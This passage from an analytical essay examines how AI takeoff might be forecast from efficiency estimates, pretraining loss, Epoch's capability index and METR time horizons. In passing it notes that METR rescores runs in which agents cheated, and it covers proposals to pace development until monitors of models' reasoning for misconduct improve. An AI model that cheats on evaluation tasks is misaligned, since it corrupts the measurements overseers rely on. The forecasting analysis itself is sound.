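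Much of the difference seems to come from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. In the experiments it rose from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one, and extrapolating to the compute of 2023 gives about 350-fold. A second scale-dependent change, a better balance between model size and training data, multiplies this by 3.7. The smaller innovations bring the total to 3,360-fold.

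In Gundlach and colleagues' account, measured efficiency can keep rising without any new invention. They imagine a series of modern transformers with the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. The transformers' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but relative to a simpler transformer it stays constant at a factor of two. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the 63% fits an advantage over the LSTM that rises with roughly the 0.35th power of compute, since 4.1^0.35 is about 1.63.

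For takeoff, the difference matters most if AI research speeds up while the supply of chips does not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares algorithmic progress to total factor productivity, which economists calculate as the part of growth that labour and capital do not explain. A forecaster who attributes all algorithmic progress to researchers will expect automated researchers to increase it very quickly. But if better algorithms help only in larger training runs, even a sudden, large improvement in them will have a limited effect until companies have enough compute to use them.

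The evidence for this is still thin. Gundlach and colleagues tested transformers with at most 29 million parameters, and the Epoch essay points out that they extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute they did not test. They also ran no experiments on training data, which the essay describes as a major source of progress. Better data would explain why models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and AI researchers might be able to improve data without larger training runs.

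### Effective compute already contains capability

Efficiency is the compute that a developer saves at equal capability, so calculating it requires measuring capability first, and the result depends on the measure chosen. Epoch AI notes that an easy performance threshold makes algorithms look unimportant, because an old model could reach it with a little more compute. A hard threshold makes algorithms look responsible for nearly all the progress, because an old model might never reach it.

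Ho, Denain and colleagues' equation shows how circular this is. They write a model's capability as

C = k × ln F + b,

where F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b₀ is the quality in the reference year, effective compute is F × e^((b − b₀)/k). Substituting this into the equation gives

C = k × ln(effective compute) + b₀.

Effective compute is therefore the capability score on a different scale, so a chart of one against the other is a straight line regardless of how AI progressed.

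One can calculate the growth in effective compute between two models without knowing how much compute either used. On Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With their average k, this difference of 1.05 points corresponds to a factor of about 500 in effective compute. The factor is about 190 with the k from Llama 2 and about 6,300 with the k from Llama 3.1.

Effective compute is still useful for dividing capability growth into two parts that a forecaster can project separately. Chip orders and budgets help project F, while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments help project b. But effective compute provides no independent check on a capability trend, and any error in the capability measure carries over to it.

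### Reinforcement learning and compute at run time

Reinforcement learning makes even physical operations harder to add up, because an operation can be worth far more in post-training than in pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration of the new post-training methods, $2 million of post-training replaces $180 million of pretraining. That advantage depended on post-training being small. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pretraining, it would catch up in eight months, and growth at that pace would then have to end. Fitting an efficiency trend to this period therefore risks treating a one-time shift in spending as a permanent growth rate.

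Models can also improve by using more compute when they answer a question. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of Scher's estimate noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the benchmark index with reasoning and 41 without. Training compute is the same in both cases, so it can't predict both scores on its own. A forecaster has to either add a variable for the compute used on each task or hold that compute at a standard amount.

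Davidson's target also depends on run-time compute, because it requires enough chips to run the AI as well as to train it. The capacity to run AI can grow much faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Once a model could perform every task, reducing the compute needed to run it could alone complete the takeoff, without further training.

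## Can pretraining loss serve as the trend line?

Pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text, measures the effect of extra computing power more directly than effective compute does. In November 2026 OpenAI published a series of losses from its own models and proposed using loss to limit AI development.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "chocolate" 25%, its loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. If it gives 90%, the loss is 0.11. The model's loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in a test text. It is measured in nats, or in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats. A model with a perplexity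 of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens.

### What ten times the compute buys

*Algorithmic progress in language models* uses the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. E reflects the unpredictability of the text itself, since no model can predict with certainty which of several good words a writer will choose. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited data, respectively. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the constants to data they reconstructed from Hoffmann's charts and got E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

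Hoffmann's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

L = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974.

Ten times the compute, split evenly, pays for 3.16 times as many parameters and 3.16 times as many tokens:

L = 1.817 + 0.055 + 0.049 = 1.921.

The loss has fallen by less than 3%, and perplexity from 7.2 to 6.8, but the part of the loss above E has fallen by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. A second drop of 0.053 would take about fifty times more compute, and a third drop of that size is impossible because it would take the loss below E.

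A small drop in loss can matter a lot, because loss is an average and most tokens are easy. Even a weak model can predict a closing bracket or the second half of a famous name. Suppose that one token in a hundred decides whether a proof works, and that a better model raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 50%. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 5, or 1.61, but the average falls by only 0.016. That is less than a third of the drop in the example above, yet the model now takes the right step five times as often. A forecaster who sees the loss curve flatten near E and concludes that progress is fading could be badly wrong.

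Developers have practical reasons to track loss. It registers small improvements, whereas a score on a very hard test can stay at zero through several generations of models. Measuring it takes one pass over text that the developer kept out of training, with no tasks to design or answers to grade. Developers can also predict it before an expensive run begins. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss on internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

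### From loss to tasks

Pretraining loss follows a predictable trend, but a forecaster also needs a link function that relates loss to capability. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues looked for one in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them at many points during training on twelve English and Chinese benchmarks. Models with equal loss got similar scores, whatever their size. On some tests, including exam questions and school mathematics, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Researchers dispute whether such jumps come from the models or from the way the tests are scored.

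Loss did well here as a surrogate by Prentice's criterion, because once Du's group knew a model's loss, knowing its size gave them almost no more information about its scores. But the models shared their data, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and basic design, all of which developers change from one generation to the next. The same year, in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues tested a more varied group of about thirty public models from many developers. Average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as loss per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

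Averages over many tests are easier to predict than single abilities. Samir Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across a set of tasks from runs with a twentieth of the compute, using an exponential curve that links error to loss. When Nicholas Lourie and colleagues re-examined such data task by task in 2025, only 39% of the cases followed a predictable trend. Their result is more relevant to forecasting takeoff, because full automation of AI research is closer to a single demanding ability than to an average of easy tests.

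### OpenAI's series

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, covers the company's base models (models before post-training) from GPT-3.5 onwards. The test text is OpenAI's own code, in what Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed, held-out snapshot. Pachocki matches several values to abilities:

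| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | below 2.2 | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | a model that began to resolve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | further transformative abilities, of a kind he can't foresee |

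The fall was very uneven. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, fitted log-perplexity with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. It fell by 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. The decline before 2026 was also less steady than the first line suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Most of the decline before 2026 therefore came in one step, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

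Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, though he adds that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a LessWrong user, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated ideas and then used computing power it already had for a few quick increases in scale. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the default hypothesis.

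The forecast depends heavily on which account is right. Reaching Pachocki's next window from 0.76 would take five or six months at the pace since February 2026, and about three years at the earlier pace. If 2026 was mostly a backlog clearing, the average since GPT-4 is a better guide than either pace. If the 0.76 model dates from about September 2026, that average is 0.043 a year, which puts the window 17 to 22 months away. A handful of models released over a few months is too little evidence to decide which rate to extend.

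### An unknown floor

Extending a straight line also ignores E, the floor on the loss, which nobody knows for OpenAI's code. Pachocki expects apparent progress to slow near the floor, while each small gain corresponds to a larger leap in intelligence. How soon it slows depends on E. Suppose, as in the Chinchilla example, that tenfold compute removes a third of the loss above E. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 then takes about 2.5 times more effective compute if E is 0.3, and about 25 times more if E is 0.6. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year (fivefold from compute, threefold from efficiency), that takes four months if E is 0.3 and 14 months if E is 0.6. These estimates are more uncertain still because the exponents for code may well be different.

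### Which text, and which tokens?

Loss per token also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. If a model's total loss on a passage is 900 nats, its loss per token is 0.90 with a tokenizer that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 with one that splits it into 900, although the model predicts the passage equally well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published series may not correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually produces fewer tokens, which raises loss per token, so the uncorrected figures would understate progress after GPT-4. Measuring loss per character or per byte, as Huang's group did, avoids the problem.

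The training data cause a harder problem. A model that has read more code will predict code better, even if it has improved at little else. OpenAI left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of its series because, given what they trained on, their skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general ability. Developers still adjust the share of code in the training mix, so part of any later fall in loss could occur because the training data match the test text more closely. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the held-out sample is small.

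In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Because the training data varied, they could not compare the models by their loss on one fixed text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If the same holds at the frontier, most pretraining progress comes from better data, the kind of progress that loss on a fixed text measures least reliably.

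### Ability that loss doesn't register

A forecaster who tracked only pretraining loss would have missed nearly three years of rapid progress at OpenAI. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the company's models improved enormously while their base-model loss barely changed. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model drastically more capable without changing its measured perplexity.

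Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal base-model perplexity, the ECI rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or mixed training data. So any loss threshold shifts over time, with later models reaching a given ability at a higher loss than earlier models needed.

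Nobody has identified a loss, fixed or drifting, at which AI could automate AI research. Pachocki admits that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and Yudkowsky replied that nobody on Earth had predicted it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not in proportion to it. Once OpenAI's models reached a loss of 0.76, they solved one problem after another that its mathematicians had long thought about, and Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He doesn't say at what loss this would happen, and he acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Experiments take computing power and time, so the mathematical results are weak evidence about when such advances would begin.

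### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing them is having a successor to the monitors that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He doubts that AI-assisted safety research will advance fast enough to make it safe to accelerate pretraining as much as would be possible.

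Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for such limits. Another commenter, Tenobrus, was unsure that perplexity was the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency. A limit on loss would cover any improvement in pretraining, including the better algorithms that a limit on compute would still allow. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, even if outsiders could at first compare only models from the same company. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that neither the essay nor TechCrunch's coverage mentions another developer accepting the proposal.

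If Ivanov's estimate holds for the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of AI progress. He considers it far from certain that the estimate would hold, especially under a cap, when developers could improve models only through post-training and run-time compute. They would then have strong reason to move their money and researchers to those methods, and progress at a fixed loss could become faster than anything in his data.

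## What do benchmark scores and capability indices track?

Benchmark scores measure finished models, so they include the gains from post-training and step-by-step reasoning that pretraining loss misses. Scores stay near zero while a test is much too hard, climb quickly once models can solve some of the problems, and flatten as they approach the maximum of 100%. This S-shaped curve makes a single benchmark hard to extrapolate, because both ends are nearly flat no matter how fast models are improving.

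When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. A forecaster in July 2025 had only two or three solved problems to go on, and one lucky answer would have changed the score by two percentage points. Even the highest achievable score was unclear. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an annotated list of its publications, less than 70% of FrontierMath as a whole was within reach of the models of October 2025. Now, a model slightly better than Astra and one far better would get nearly the same score on Tier 4.

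The two scores also come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, as part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A correct solution gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so part of the rise may come from the corrections.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its task, manages its memory and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness and at 99.9% with one that uses memory-management features OpenAI designed. ARC Prize compares models by the lower figure, which is the right one for measuring how fast models improve, but the higher figure may be closer to what a company could achieve with the model in practice.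 Epoch AI found that the harness and the company serving the model affect benchmark scores more than any other part of the set-up.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks

Epoch AI observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that scores level off near the maximum. The ECI avoids this limit by putting easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its statistical model, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams.

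Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that level. Solving for capability, with p for the score, gives

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α.

Suppose two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 80% on Easy and 20% on Hard. Since ln(0.8/0.2)/0.1 is 13.9, Easy's difficulty is 13.9 points below A's capability and Hard's is 13.9 points above it. Model B takes only Easy, model C takes only Hard, and both score 50%. Each model's capability then equals the difficulty of its test, so C is almost 28 points more capable than B, although they have the same score and no test in common.

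Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues fitted the original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The estimated capabilities rise steadily over time, and the statistical model did not assume this, because it was given no information about release dates or training compute.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding ten points to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores are also quite uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the recent pace.

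The slope also determines how long a benchmark remains informative. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and an earlier ARC-AGI test have the same difficulty, but Epoch AI estimates slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. If the best models gain 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. Forecasts for the newest benchmarks are less reliable. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these tests because most models still score near zero on them. This would make the forecast dates too late.

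### What a point is worth

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a single ECI value is meaningless without another to compare it with. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Under the ECI formula, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by e^α, where α varies by benchmark. The odds double every 3.3 points on ARC-AGI and every 8.7 points on WeirdML.

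Multiplying the odds of success by the same factor can have very different practical effects. With ARC-AGI's slope, a ten-point gain centred on the benchmark's difficulty raises the score from 26% to 74%. The same gain raises a score of 98.5% only to 99.8%, which hardly matters to a user who checks every answer. But if a job requires a thousand such steps to all be correct, and errors are independent, the chance of finishing it rises from less than one in a million to about one in six. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz expects that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 won't be appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but strongly recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

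Other quantities rise exponentially with the index. When Epoch launched the ECI, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points.

The larger problem for a forecaster is that nobody has shown which score would correspond to automated AI research. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and got a score equivalent to roughly 190 on today's scale. They could explain what that score would mean only by comparing it to past progress (about two jumps the size of the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5) or by converting it into a time horizon.

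### The trend and the break of April 2024

These are some of the record scores in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
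| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found a break in April 2024, when growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch linked the change to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. But OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, until September 2024, five months later. The analysis also used scores from as far back as December 2021, and Epoch urges caution about estimates from before 2023.

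In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted one line to reasoning models and another to non-reasoning models. The first rose 14 points a year and the second rose 6. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already almost five points above the other. Reasoning models therefore brought a sudden gain, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace, as well as faster growth afterwards. A single line with one bend can only represent the sudden gain as growth over time, which may be why the fitted bend came so early.

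The slope also depends on the starting model. A straight line to Claude Fable 5's score rises 11 points a year from GPT-4, 16.5 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 from o1. Starting with GPT-4 lowers the slope because its score was unusually high for its time; the next record, almost a year later, was only 0.3 points higher. Reaching a hypothetical target 30 points above Fable 5 would take 2.7 years at the slope measured from GPT-4, but 1.8 years at the slope measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

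A straight line is also a poor guide to any particular few months. By mid-August 2026 no model in Epoch's data had beaten Fable 5's score from June, although the trend had reached 164.5. A later chart by Globaïa, also based on Epoch's data, shows the frontier at 174. That score may belong to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates to 9 November. If so, it is about six points above the trend and at the top of Epoch's 90% range for that week. Some of the gap may come from Epoch refitting every score when new results arrive. Globaïa's chart gives GPT-4 a score of 122, four points below the September figure.

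The acceleration may also cover fewer kinds of task than the index suggests. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. But reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that tasks without such checks may not have sped up as much. AI research includes both kinds of task, since a computer can check whether a program runs, but it may take months to learn whether choosing a particular experiment was right.

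### Did Claude Mythos Preview break the trend?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported a sharp upward bend in AECI, its internal version of the index. The online note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that AECI combines external benchmarks with Anthropic's own, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. By a rough reading of Anthropic's chart, Mythos Preview scored about 161, eight points more than Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. That gain would have taken six months at the previous pace.

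The size of the acceleration depends on where the trend bends. On Anthropic's figures, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the bend is at Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is at Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Moving the bend by one model more than doubles the new rate because the steep segment depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI assistance, and said it did not know whether the new slope would continue. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suspected larger or better pretraining. Both explanations are consistent with either a one-off advance or a lasting change of pace. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement, was back on the old trend, but it reportedly belongs to a smaller class of model, so it is weak evidence about the frontier. The technology writer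 Ramez Naam converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's scale and got a less impressive result. His conversion may contain errors, since his score for an older model, Claude 3 Opus, differs from the public one.

In Epoch AI's data, the jump looks smaller for the industry than for Anthropic. Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 on Epoch's scale. Even if all eight points of the jump applied on that scale, Mythos Preview would have scored 163 in early April, when the trend was at 159.5 with a 90% range of 157 to 164. Anthropic had been behind OpenAI, whose GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March and whose GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 later in April, so part of the jump was catching up. Claude Fable 5, the first public model from the same line as Mythos Preview, came out in June and scored within a point of the trend. Mythos Preview was probably a real jump for Anthropic, but it put the industry at most about three months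 ahead of the trend.

### A straight line from effective compute

The AI Futures Project's model converts effective compute into ECI with a linear function of its logarithm:

ECI = a + b × log₁₀(effective compute).

The group chooses a and b to match the current score and growth rate. In August 2026, it took these to be 161 points and 15 points a year. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, its logarithm rises by 1.18 a year, so b is about 13 points per tenfold increase. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, b is about 9. Either way, if help from AI doubled the growth rate of the logarithm, the index would gain 30 points a year.

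Effective compute is derived from capability scores, so ECI scores alone cannot contradict this equation. Testing it requires varying compute while keeping the algorithms and data fixed. The equation predicts that every tenfold increase in compute will then produce the same gain.

Meta's Llama models allow a rough test of the equation, because Meta trained all sizes within a generation on about the same amount of text, so compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. In Epoch's September data, Llama 2 gains 15 points between its 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. Llama 3.1 gains 10 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters, or 11 per tenfold increase in parameters, but only 3.5 points between 70 and 405 billion, or about 5 per tenfold increase. The gains shrink with scale, contrary to the equation. However, the 90% intervals for these models are 6 to 17 points wide,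 and Meta used its largest Llama 3.1 model to improve the post-training of the smaller ones, which would narrow the gap.

A slowdown in compute growth would also test the equation, but only weakly. If training runs stop getting longer and compute growth falls from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year, the equation predicts a rise of 13 points a year instead of 15, provided efficiency keeps growing threefold a year. Ordinary noise could hide that difference for years. If the index kept rising at the same rate while both compute and separately measured efficiency stalled, that would be stronger evidence against the equation. The AI Futures Project itself increasingly doubts that training compute can be treated as a single number that determines capability.

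### Flawed tests and private models

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of fixing real software bugs, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates their scores. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had checks that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. A model's score can therefore level off because the remaining problems are flawed, even if the model is still improving. Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld, a test of using a computer, and found that success often depends on interpreting ambiguous instructions and that the test changes over time.

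Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of one bad test, but it does not help if developers optimise for most of them. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI can overestimate models' capabilities for this reason. To limit selective reporting, Epoch runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards. Misreporting seems less of a concern, because Epoch found in 2025 that developers had accurately reported recent models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Like exaggeration in staff surveys, optimisation for benchmarks distorts the trend only if the optimisation is increasing.

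Companies also have models that outsiders cannot test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safeguards complicated measurements of Claude Fable 5. Some requests triggered a refusal or a switch to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which happened on about 8% of the tasks in one composite index. Evaluators had to choose between measuring the model's own ability and measuring what a customer would get. They could not test Mythos 5, the less restricted version. Public scores therefore lag behind the models that companies use for their own research, which matter most for automating that research. If the lag is growing, public scores miss part of an acceleration.

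### One number for many skills

The ECI is based on the assumption that a single number can summarise a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but find it a useful approximation. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values explain 81% of the variation on average. The remaining differences follow a pattern in which Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse. In May 2026 Epoch AI still found Claude unusually strong at software engineering and weak at mathematics. Two models with equal ECI can therefore differ in how close they are to automating a company's coding.

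Scores on different benchmarks rise together either because skills generalise, so that a model trained on mathematics also becomes better at law, or because developers are working on every popular benchmark at once. Epoch has not determined which explanation is correct. The second would be worse for a takeoff forecast, because abilities that nobody tests could then fall far behind the index.

AI may still be weak at learning on the job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI can improve at a task through repeated attempts. The first results suggest that it struggles to. Epoch AI also reviewed benchmarks based on economically valuable work. It expects progress on them to go along with economic usefulness, but considers the tasks too self-contained for high scores to indicate full automation. Benchmark problems come with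 instructions and materials, whereas a researcher often has to work out what the problem is, get information from colleagues and deal with the consequences of earlier decisions.

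## What does the length of tasks that agents complete predict?

The time horizon expresses an agent's ability in hours of skilled human work, a more familiar unit than an ECI point. It doesn't measure how long an agent can work unattended, though readers often think it does. Agents usually finish a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

### How METR turns timed tasks into a trend

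*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. They average about five years' experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if three people take one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

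METR then connects a model to a harness and runs it six times on each task. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task for the original study.) Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and rescore them where necessary.

Next, METR fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the logarithm of task length. It can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

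where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the rate is 50%. Setting it to 80% gives a horizon of h × 4^(−1/b).

On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply a b of about 0.8. The same curve would give GPT-5 a 26% chance on an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

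A 50% horizon also averages over very different tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

### Seven months or three?

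*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded values for most of the series. The last row is METR's lower bound for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Release or announcement | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
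| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The original study found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured earlier. The doubling time was 196 days over the full series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, so the choice of starting year changes the annual growth factor almost fivefold. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

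Most other estimates from 2026 put the current doubling time at around four months. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, estimates tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

METR updated its measurements again in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

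### How far away is a month of work?

A work-month is about 167 hours and a work-year about 2,000. By the arrival-date formula, a horizon of 16 hours needs log₂(167/16), or 3.4, doublings to reach a work-month and 7.0 to reach a work-year. Counting from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the dates are:

| Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | January 2028 | January 2030 |
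| 131 days | June 2027 | October 2028 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | August 2028 |
| 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |

Sixteen hours is the longest horizon METR's earlier tasks could measure, so Mythos Preview's true horizon may have been longer. If it was 32 hours, every date in the table would be one doubling time earlier, which is three months in the last row and more than six months in the first.

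Requiring higher reliability delays the forecast dates. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, the length of tasks it completes 80% of the time, at four hours. A work-year is nine doublings longer, so at four months per doubling the 80% horizon would reach it in April 2029, eight months later than the 50% horizon.

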